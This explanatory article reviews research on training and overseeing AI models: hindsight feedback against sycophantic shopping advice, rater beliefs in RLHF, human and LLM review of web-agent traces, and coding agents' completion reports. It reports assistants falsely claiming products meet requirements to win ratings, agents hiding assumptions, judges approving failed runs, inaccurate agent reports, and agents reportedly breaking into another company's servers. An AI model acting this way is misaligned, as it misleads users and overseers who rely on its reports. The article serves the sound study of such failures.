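In one test conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. The three options cost $1,807, $1,475 and $953. Only the assistant could read the product list, which showed that the two more expensive sets played 3D films but did not specify whether the cheapest did. An assistant trained on foresight feedback told the customer that all three could play them, and the customer chose the $953 set. An assistant trained on hindsight feedback pointed out that the cheapest set's 3D capability was not specified, and the customer bought the $1,475 set.

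At this point the first customer has the better deal and no reason to complain. The rating instructions reserved the lowest mark for misleading or incorrect information, but a customer can't detect such information without seeing the product list. Under hindsight feedback, the customer would learn whether the set meets the requirement before giving a rating, and if it doesn't, the $522 saving would matter little.

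Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its real utility. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the $953 set cannot play 3D films, it scores −1, the $1,475 set scores 1, and the $1,807 set scores 1,475 / 1,807, or 0.82.

### Higher ratings, worse purchases

The experiments covered three settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing a course. Each setting had ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants, and each customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight other features. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, simulated both the customers and the outcomes. As a customer, it talked to two assistants, made its choices and picked the assistant it preferred. The assistants were smaller Llama models, trained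 on 10,000 such comparisons per setting.

Liang and colleagues used two main training methods. PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses a reward model to score new answers, as in ordinary RLHF. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the assistant to fit the recorded choices without a reward model. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B in the marketplace, with satisfaction and utility both on a scale from −1 to 1. In the hindsight rows, raters learned only whether the product they had bought met their requirement.

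| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Real utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Foresight | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Foresight | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A satisfaction score of 0.97 equals 4.9 out of 5. Since no purchase can score below −1, an average utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of these very satisfied customers bought something unsuitable. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction to about 3.8 out of 5, so a company that watched only its ratings would have kept the worse assistant. PPO did more damage than DPO under foresight feedback, perhaps because it let the assistant try new claims and find the ones that pleased customers most.

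Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern on restaurants and courses. Training on foresight feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while training on hindsight feedback raised utility.

Both Llama assistants are small and old by 2026 standards, but people's preference for agreeable advice is not specific to them. Stanford (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which chatbots often affirmed users' behavior even when it was harmful or illegal. The users became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, and still preferred the agreeable chatbot.

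### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for ten of the marketplace scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used an assistant trained on foresight feedback and ten used one trained on hindsight feedback. They could ask about the feature they needed and the price before deciding whether to buy. Everyone gave a rating from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

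| Measure | Foresight-trained assistant | Hindsight-trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (purchases returned) | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given before the outcome was known did not distinguish between the two assistants. For the foresight-trained assistant, these ratings also had no significant correlation with real utility, so a high rating did not indicate that the customer had bought the right thing. The correlation was significant for the hindsight-trained assistant, presumably because customers who were told the truth could judge their purchase immediately.

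The participants were not spending their own money, and the assistant was their only source of information. Most real shops publish specifications and reviews, so buyers would catch some false claims before the purchase. The study's findings apply better to advice that people cannot easily check, such as which of two courses will be better taught.

A separate test compared Llama 3.1 70B with human raters to see whether it was a fair substitute for them. Thirty people judged each of ten scenarios, and in all ten the majority preferred the same assistant as the model did. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about once in 20 attempts.

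The training also affected tasks unrelated to shopping. On HaluEval, a set of tests for spotting invented content, Llama 3 8B's question-answering accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after foresight training in the marketplace and 58% after hindsight training. On TrustLLM, which covers several kinds of trustworthiness, the model refused 62% of requests for private information before training, 58% after foresight training and 71% after hindsight training. Some other scores barely changed, but hindsight training did better than foresight training on every measure Liang and colleagues reported.

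### Why an invented outcome can help

A simulated consequence can improve ratings of advice, even if the assistant's own model does the simulating, as long as the simulator never receives the conversation and so can't be influenced by the assistant's claims. Suppose the assistant leaves the customer 95% sure that the $953 television plays 3D films. The customer then expects a utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. A simulator given only the product information might put the chance at 10%, for an expected utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. A more confident sales pitch can raise the customer's 95% but not the simulator's 10%, so the assistant gains nothing by lying, even if the right figure was 5% or 20%.

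Knowing the outcome does not fully remove the influence of the conversation, because the rater remembers both and may still rate a charming assistant somewhat more favorably.

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by having the assistant's own model, Llama 2 7B, generate the outcomes. With PPO, real utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large simulator and −0.71 with foresight feedback. Satisfaction was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 with the large simulator. Most of the benefit therefore remained despite the loss of accuracy. But whether a television has a feature is a fact about the product, which is much easier to simulate than whether someone will be happy in a new job.

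A hopeful simulator is more dangerous than an inaccurate one. Suppose that no television in the shop meets the customer's requirement. An honest assistant tells the customer so, the customer buys nothing, and the score is 0. A dishonest assistant sells the cheapest set. If the simulator wrongly reports a suitable purchase with probability q, the dishonest sale scores on average

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

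The lie scores −0.4 when q is 30%, so training discourages it. When q is 60% it scores 0.2, so training rewards it even though its real utility is still −1. With foresight feedback from a customer who believes the assistant completely, q is 100%.

Liang and colleagues correctly argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, because its answers don't affect them, but the assistant can still exploit those errors. For example, if the simulator is usually right but assumes that a product has any feature its description omits, the assistant will score higher by steering customers toward products with vague descriptions. Similarly, robot policies can learn movements that work only in video from a world model that overpredicts success.

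Hindsight can also miss bad advice when the simulator shows only the outcome of the customer's choice. In one test, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The models at $950 and $770 had them, and the description of a third, at $584, didn't specify. The hindsight-trained assistant mentioned only the $950 model and called it the only one that met the requirement. The customer bought it and would have been content, because the simulated outcome would confirm that the racks were adjustable and reveal nothing about the $770 model. The harm is small, since the purchase scores 770 / 950, or 0.81, but this kind of hindsight does not penalize the assistant for withholding information about the alternative. Liang and colleagues also trained assistants with raters who learned the full facts about all the options, which would expose this omission.

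### Harm after the simulation ends

Liang and colleagues prove that a longer view of the future brings a rater's choices closer to those of someone who could see all of it. The proof assumes that each period's reward lies between fixed limits r_min and r_max, that rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor γ per period, and that raters choose by the same noisy formula as in Christiano and colleagues' work on clips. If the rater sees N periods, the error in comparing two outcomes is at most

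γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 a day. With a γ of 0.9, the total cannot exceed 10, and the possible error is 3.1 after ten days and 0.05 after 50. With a γ of 0.99, distant days matter much more, so the total can reach 100 and the possible error after 50 days is still 60. The guarantee is therefore weak when distant days matter most. It also covers only how far ahead the rater sees, and holds only if what the rater sees is right.

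The effects of financial advice can take decades to appear. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that researchers simulated people following chatbots' advice on saving and investing from age 22 to 89. The advice was better than the researchers had expected, but it varied with who had written the question. Chatbots recommended lower saving rates to people who had never used AI for financial advice, which left them with 6% less wealth at 60 than experienced users. Women ended up with 4% less than men because the chatbots advised them to hold fewer shares. Spread evenly from age 22 to 60, a 4% gap is about 0.1% a year, which is too small for a customer to notice in time to lower a rating.

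Emotional effects can also change direction or fade. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which some people talked to an AI that sought a relationship with them and others to one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking AI improved mood more during conversations, by 2.5 percentage points, but this gain shrank with repetition and brought no lasting psychological benefit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants completed the second survey, and the study did not assign anyone to use a companion, so other changes in their lives may explain part of the result.

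Waiting for a real outcome does not settle whether advice helped, either. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of the first group said they had followed the AI's advice. On a five-point scale, those who had followed it rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher than those who had not.

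Those ratings alone don't show that the advice worked, because the raters couldn't know what would have happened without it. People in the control group who followed advice about hobbies gave it just as much extra credit, and by then the two groups' well-being did not differ. People who act on advice may be more ready to make changes anyway, or may want to believe that the effort was worthwhile.

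*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) simulated further ahead by having a language model write out chains of events that might follow from an answer and estimate their effects on different groups of people. Using these projections as feedback improved models' responses, including on prompts whose harms are not immediately obvious. It is much harder to check whether the projected events would happen than whether a television plays 3D films.

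### The path beside the cliff

A rater may also misjudge what an AI system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car takes a short route along the edge of a cliff, and in the other it takes a longer route well away from the edge. It doesn't fall in either clip, so a rater who assumes that the car will always drive perfectly should prefer the short route. But training on that preference teaches the car to drive near cliffs, where it may slip.

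Suppose that arriving by the short route is worth 10, arriving by the long route is worth 7 because it takes more time, and falling is worth −50. If the car falls from the short route with probability p and never from the long one, the short route is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 10 − 60p

The two routes are worth the same when p, the chance of a fall, is 5%. At 1% the short route is worth 9.4 and the rater should prefer it, but at 20% it is worth −2. If the car passes ten dangerous points, a slip rate of one in 200 at each brings the total risk to about 5%. A rater cannot tell from the clips whether the car is that reliable. The 5% threshold also depends on how bad a fall is, and drops to 0.6% if a fall is worth −500.

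Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge an action by the best the agent could achieve after training, not by what a perfect agent could achieve. They prove that if a rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ) in expected return, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, an error of 0.5 could reduce the expected return by up to 5. The proof covers a simple case in which raters compare single steps without random mistakes and the agent obeys every preference.

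They also tested the idea in a small simulated grid with cliffs, where the agent sometimes moved at random. Simulated raters assumed a rate of random moves that could be right or wrong. The table shows the trained agent's average return.

| Rate the rater assumed | Real rate 0% | Real rate 10% | Real rate 30% | Real rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
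| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent that made random moves 10% of the time, which did better with raters who assumed it made none. Too much caution also hurt performance. An agent that never moved randomly scored 7.92 with raters who assumed this and 1.71 with raters who expected random moves 30% of the time.

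Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs affect their ratings. They recruited 259 participants and analyzed the answers of 138 after checking for attention and balancing the groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. All three groups then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

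People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen good driving. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had seen the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious. The third group did not differ significantly from either. The analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about, so the result may not apply to hesitant raters. But everyone judged clips from the same set, so something outside the clips changed their judgments.

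Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of the agent's current behavior before they judge it. A developer could abuse this by choosing only flattering examples, so the examples should be a representative sample.

Hindsight feedback could help here too, by showing the rater what the trained car does after the clip ends. But a single outcome may be lucky. When the risk of falling is 20%, the long route is better on average, yet four out of five drives along the cliff end safely. A rater who sees one outcome for each route will prefer the short one about 80% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices will score the short route higher, because the choices only record which drive went better, not by how much. Raters would need to see many outcomes of each route together, or score how bad each outcome was.

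### Training advisers on real results

When a computer can check the final result, developers can reward advice without asking anyone to rate it. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) presents a method called CADDIE, in which an adviser model comments on another model's work partway through a task. The other model continues with the comments in view, and its final result determines the adviser's reward, so comments that sound wise but don't help earn no reward. CADDIE trains only the adviser, so a better result cannot come from further training of the model that does the work.

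A reviewer who knows how a task ended may demand advice that nobody could have given at the time. To avoid this, *AdviSD* (2026) has one model review each piece of advice after seeing the result, but instructs the model that rewrites the advice to use only facts that were available when the advice was given.

Neither method can learn from an outcome that nobody observes. *Beyond Reactive Safety* can at least simulate one, but an assistant that learns from its users' reactions has to act before it gets any. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which examines assistants that offer help unprompted, points out that such a system receives a rejection after a poor suggestion but no information about whether someone needed help when it stayed silent. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing likewise received no further information before their second rating, so an assistant that talked a customer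 out of a good television would not have lost points for it.

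## Web agents reviewed from their logs, summaries and screenshots

Users can often check a web agent's result right away by opening the cart or looking up the price. But a thorough check can take as long as the task itself, so they tend to read the agent's trace instead, which consists of the step descriptions, summaries and screenshots that the software shows them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who recorded the mistaken shopping log, ran three studies of how people review these traces, using Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft Research. In the last study, people accepted almost half of the wrong answers they saw, and a display designed to expose errors didn't change that. Language models now review many such traces too, and the best of them make far fewer false approvals than the model judges of 2025.

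### Pizza, tuna and an aquarium

Magentic-UI begins with a plan that the user can edit. While it works, one panel lists each action and the reason for it, and summarizes groups of actions. Another panel shows the live browser and saved screenshots. Magentic-UI asks for approval before irreversible steps and finishes with a summary headed "Final Answer".

In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at the same time, to imitate people who leave an agent working and come back later. They could take over the browser, change the plan or try again, so a wrong final result means the person did not fix the agent's error. The researchers checked the results by hand and excluded attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

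| Task | Attempts | Wrong | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 | Log listed three items, cart held two |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 | Agent did not scroll down to the appetizers |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | Agent estimated a child's ticket price it could not find |

The agent estimated the child's price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them went on to find the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

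The agent seems to have made whichever assumption took the least effort. The aquarium's website requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent consistently treated the family as non-residents. For a children's museum that lists all its prices on one page, it consistently treated them as residents. To catch the first assumption, a reader of the log would have to notice that the agent never ticked the box. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether automated monitors can find important choices like these that the agent did not mention to its user, and point to the evidence for them.

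Some participants noticed a problem and let it pass. One saw that the agent was not using the official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. Another received five of the six relevant recipes and considered that good enough. The second decision is not clearly a mistake, since users may settle for less than they asked for. The three participants who noticed that aquarium prices varied by day also disagreed about whether the right answer should use the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only.

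### Three ways to shorten the log

Participants found the full log long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text that linked its claims to screenshots. The specification display listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each completed requirement.

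Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged finished runs. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one. The researchers wrote the displays by hand based on the agent's account of its work, so the specification could show a check mark for a requirement that the agent had only claimed to meet. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
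|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Reviewers often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. This is weak evidence of success when failed runs also follow sensible plans. Suppose 90% of successful runs and 80% of failed runs look reasonable in outline. If half of all runs succeed, a reasonable outline raises the chance of success only from 50% to 53%. The flowchart showed reviewers this outline and left out most of the detail where errors occurred. One participant said it would reveal an error only if "the overall assumption is incorrect".

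The amount of evidence also persuaded people. One person accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others believed they had checked everything but had not opened all the screenshots.

Knowing the agent's process did help when a whole step was missing. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child. The specification made such omissions easier to see because it listed what had to be true, regardless of how the agent did the task. It also showed what the agent had failed to find, whereas one participant felt that the other displays conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

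Reviewers caught six more wrong answers with the specification than with the flowchart, but each display had its own tasks, so easier tasks might explain the difference. Reviewers also spent over two minutes longer per answer with the specification and returned to the full log more often. The extra time may have helped as much as the specification itself. On average, participants liked the original log least, but the eight who also ranked the displays for checking answers put it first.

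### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full log and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant the requirement's status was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser freely.

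The published accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one. People gave 48 verdicts with each display, 24 of them on wrong answers, so they made 13 mistakes with the old display and 11 with the new. The confidence scores are consistent with two rejections of right answers under the old display, and there are no scores for such rejections under the new one. By this calculation, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

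| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

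The small gain in accuracy therefore came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers. People did not catch more errors with the new display, but those who caught one did so about 40 seconds sooner.

The change in confidence may matter more in practice. With the old display, people who accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident than people who accepted a right one, so a rule such as "check again if you are unsure" would have led people to recheck some of the mistakes. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both cases, so the same rule would have helped little.

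Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to this false confidence, since some of them repeated the agent's mistaken claims. Participants tended to check whatever was easiest to verify. Nine of the twelve checked calculations, for example, and people often missed errors elsewhere. They also couldn't easily tell whether the agent had searched widely enough. One said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong".

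These numbers are rough. Even if all 24 verdicts were independent, a measured false approval rate of 46% would be compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 65%, and verdicts by the same person are not independent. The confidence interval for the new display's effect on accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. All participants worked for one technology firm and had used AI agents before. Many also did the task themselves in the browser, which probably raised accuracy with both displays and may have hidden a difference between them. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, so ordinary users might accept more wrong answers.

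A better display can help people find out what an agent did. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered factual questions about agents' traces, such as which files an agent had produced, and a new interface raised their accuracy from 80% to 93%. But someone can know which price the agent copied and still not know that it was wrong. Changing when people review may also do less than expected. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents, in which the choice of method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than it affected whether they could correct them.

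### Language models as reviewers

Researchers test agents on far more tasks than people can review, so they often use LLM judges. An early test of these judges was AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 web-agent runs labeled by experts. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, report that no LLM judge exceeded 70% precision on it, so at least 30% of the runs each judge approved had failed. Rule-based checks, which compare the result with fixed conditions written for each task, undercounted successes. Such rules can reject a valid result that their writers did not foresee.

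The experts' labels are open to dispute. An annotator working with Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had labeled successful and disagreed with eight of the labels. In one of these runs, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a screenshot of a desktop computer, but it chose one showing a phone screen. Such labels distort a judge's measured error rates, as faulty tests do when code is evaluated.

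*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 real websites, and a judge called WebJudge. WebJudge lists the key points of a task, rates each screenshot for relevance, and bases its verdict on the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions. It doesn't use the agent's final answer, which may be false. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on about 85% of runs, and its estimates of agents' success rates differed from human estimates by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The OSU NLP Group, which runs the benchmark, still keeps separate leaderboards for automatic and human evaluation.

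WebJudge did worse when Rosset and colleagues tested it on runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. They compared it with an older judge from the WebVoyager benchmark and with their own Universal Verifier. In-house experts labeled 140 of the runs, and annotators from an outside firm labeled another 106, on tasks from Online-Mind2Web. The precision figures in the table are calculated from the published error rates and scores.

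| Judge and set of runs | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Precision (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, in-house set | 45% | 24% | 70% |
| WebJudge, in-house set | 22% | 33% | 83% |
| Universal Verifier, in-house set | 1% | 32% | 99% |
| WebVoyager judge, outside set | 60% | 12% | 22% |
| WebJudge, outside set | 40% | 12% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, outside set | 8% | 31% | 61% |

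Precision was much lower on the outside set partly because only about one run in six succeeded there, compared with more than half of the in-house runs. The Universal Verifier approved only 8% of the failed outside runs, but these made up about four in ten of its approvals. A developer who uses such a judge to select successful runs from a weak agent will therefore collect many failures.

The Universal Verifier runs on GPT-5.2, a newer model than the other two judges used. When Rosset and colleagues gave WebJudge the same model, its false approval rate on the in-house set fell from 22% to 7%, but its false rejection rate rose from 33% to 57%. WebJudge became stricter but no better at telling successes from failures. Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design. It writes a list of criteria before seeing the run, so it cannot tailor them to what the agent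 did, and then looks for the most relevant screenshots for each criterion separately.

The choice of judge can substantially change a published result. On the WebVoyager benchmark, an agent based on GPT-5 had a success rate of 90.6% under the original judge and 71.0% under the Universal Verifier. For Fara-7B, the rates were 74.6% and 37.9%. Vague tasks cause some of the disagreement between reviewers. Human annotators reached 95.9% agreement on *Emergence WebVoyager*, a revision of the benchmark with clearer rules for tasks and annotators.

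### A simple judge for phone agents

Judges did better in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers collected 931 runs by agents operating 59 Android apps, and human annotators counted 53% of the runs as successful. The simplest judge received the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. Using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it matched the human label 90.9% of the time. Pairs of annotators had agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

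This accuracy cannot be compared directly with the 70% precision limit on AgentRewardBench, because precision also depends on how many runs succeed, and at least half of the runs there failed. Still, AgentRewardBench's own method reached up to 89.3% accuracy on the phone tasks with a newer model, so better models probably account for some of the improvement.

Using 48 screenshots instead of only the final one also raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model. The final screenshot may not show something the agent completed earlier. But when Wang and colleagues kept the total number of pixels the same, 192 tiny screenshots worked worse than 12 or 48 larger ones. Adding a text description of the buttons and other elements on the screen made little difference by itself. WebJudge was 3.1 points less accurate than the simple judge and processed 20 times as much data.

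Different models given similar judging instructions made opposite mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined runs that at least four of five more elaborate judging methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs, and 30 were successes that the judges rejected, often because they relied too heavily on the last screenshot. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, and 71 were failures that the judges approved. The Qwen judges often overlooked a condition, such as the requirement that a parking lot be the nearest one, or accepted a partly finished task.

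Combining judges lets a developer trade false approvals against rejected successes. When at least three of six methods had to approve a run, 90.0% of approvals were right and the judges rejected 6.7% of the successes. Requiring five votes raised the share of correct approvals to 95.1%, but the judges then rejected 32.6% of the successes. These figures imply that the share of failed runs approved fell from about 12% to 4%.

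The better setting depends on the use. Judges' overall accuracy predicted which ones would rank agents correctly, but precision alone did not. In training, false approvals may do more damage because they reward an agent for failing. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent using two judges that were equally accurate but had precisions of 93.7% and 80.2%. At its best, the agent trained with the more precise judge succeeded on 42.6% of the easier tasks, compared with 39.9% for the other. But the two agents were tied on the full set of tasks by the end of training, so this is only weak evidence that false approvals do more damage.

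The phone benchmark scores only whether the agent succeeded, not wasted steps or partial progress. The agents used emulated phones, and none of their actions affected a real service. The human annotators also worked from recordings of the runs, so anything that left no sign in a recording could mislead both them and the judges, and their agreement would then hide the error.

### Looking beyond the screen

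A judge cannot detect an error that leaves no trace in what it is shown, even if its results suggest that it can. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs from a simulated customer support desk and inserted one fault into each. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that was shown only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type of fault. But it flagged the correct runs just as often, because the request and reply were the same in both.

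Mohammadi recommends subtracting the share of correct runs that a judge flags from the share of faulty runs it flags. The result equals 1 minus the sum of the false approval and false rejection rates, the same quantity that determined whether generated video could rank robot policies correctly. It was zero here when the judge read only the final reply. When the same model was given the full run and told to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of the 100 correct runs. Real logs are messier than those of a scripted support desk, so a perfect score is unlikely elsewhere, but the comparison shows how much a judge can miss by reading only the final reply.

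Even the full log and every screenshot may not show the software's true state. *WindowsWorld* (2026) reports that a judge of desktop agents wrongly approved runs when an action appeared to have worked but another window hid the actual result. It also wrongly rejected runs when the agent briefly reached the right state and then minimized the window. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a program that read the application's state directly. Across the same 120 runs, the program agreed with human reviewers on 113 and the judge agreed with them on 95. Some of the runs the judge misread looked approximately right on the screen.

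A state check also has limits. It covers only the conditions its author wrote down, and a score based on it can make a serious mistake look small. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used both a state check and an LLM judge to evaluate assistants that work from users' pictures. The state check gave partial credit for how closely the final data matched the expected changes, so an appointment with the right title, guests and time would score well even if it was on the wrong day. The judge read the whole conversation and approved a run only if it met five criteria, including accurate information and no side effects. One version of GPT-5.4 had the highest state score of any model, 0.865 out of 1, but the judge approved only 41.5% of its runs.

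Three experts also reviewed 100 of the runs. This judge approved only two of the 56 runs that most of the experts considered failures, and it rejected 12 of the 44 they considered successes, a number calculated from the published figures. Success rates based on its verdicts are therefore probably too low.

### Scoring the work and the result separately

The reviewers in the Magentic-UI studies had one question to answer: was the result correct? Many of them answered it by judging how sensibly the agent had worked. Rosset and colleagues propose scoring the two separately. Their process score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the agent carried out each part of the task:

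process score = points earned / maximum points, counting only the criteria that apply

The outcome score records, as a yes or no, whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but cannot get past a login page can receive a full process score and still fail on outcome. The process score also ignores conditions that never arose. For example, a user might ask for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the organic ones have sold out. If organic blueberries are available, the agent loses no process points on the second condition.

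The verifier scores each criterion on what the agent could reasonably have done at that point, so that it doesn't punish one mistake several times. In one task, the agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest last name and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. The outcome was still a failure. The verifier also checks for actions that nobody requested. For example, one agent was asked to compare shipping options for a car part, and it also put the part in a shopping cart.

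Process and outcome scores can differ widely. On the WebTailBench benchmark, the GPT-5 agent passed on process in 63.5% of tasks but on outcome in only 39.9%. A reviewer who approved every run with good process would have accepted many that didn't give the user what they asked for.

Rosset and colleagues also observed people making this mistake. The outside annotators judged each run on their own, then read the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator concluded that "a workflow can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step". The annotator described a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters and sorted by price, so the annotator trusted the result, but a cheaper car was visible in the list. In another run,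 the agent found the names of the maps the user wanted but never gave them to the user.

Only one of the 34 changes went against the verifier, so the annotators may sometimes have deferred to it. Agreement measured after they had read its reasons therefore partly reflects its influence. The Porsche example is stronger evidence, because anyone can see the cheaper car in the screenshot.

Process is still hard to judge when it is scored separately from outcome. Before they saw the verifier's reasons, pairs of annotators had an agreement score of 0.57 on outcome and 0.45 on process, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Developers still need to know about process because an agent can get the right result in an unacceptable way. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during an evaluation.

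The OSWorld-Pro benchmark divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 smaller goals. Annotators labeled which goal each step served, whether that goal was possible, and whether the step made progress toward it or completed it. On a 100-point scale, the best LLM judge came within about three points of people at recognizing completed goals. But it scored only 74.7 at recognizing progress, compared with 94.1 for people, and 61.9 at recognizing whether a goal was possible, compared with 91.6.

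More reasoning did not solve the second problem. Human annotators marked goals as impossible in 15.3% of their labels. The same model did so in 9.7% of cases without reasoning and in only 5.1% with the most reasoning. A process score is not supposed to penalize an agent for obstacles it could not overcome, but a judge will do so if it assumes the agent overlooked a menu option that did not exist.

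## Agents' own reports that a task is done

People who review a web agent can look through its log and screenshots, but many people who use coding agents read only the report the agent writes at the end. This report lists what the agent changed, what it tested and whether the work is finished. If the agent has misunderstood what it achieved, its report will contain the same mistake. In a sample of 435 real reports, 37% contained at least one claim that was false or unsupported by the agent's own records.

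### Where the reports came from

Developers who install Entire.io, an open-source logging tool, can publish their sessions with coding agents alongside their code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered these logs into a dataset that held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects by September 2026. Each log contains the developer's messages and the agent's replies, file edits and commands, so researchers can compare what an agent claimed with what it did. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

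These developers volunteered their logs and worked on public projects, so they may not be typical. In February, agents wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept in under 20% of sessions. In recent months, they did so in over 50%. A developer who writes none of the code probably depends more on the agent's account of it.

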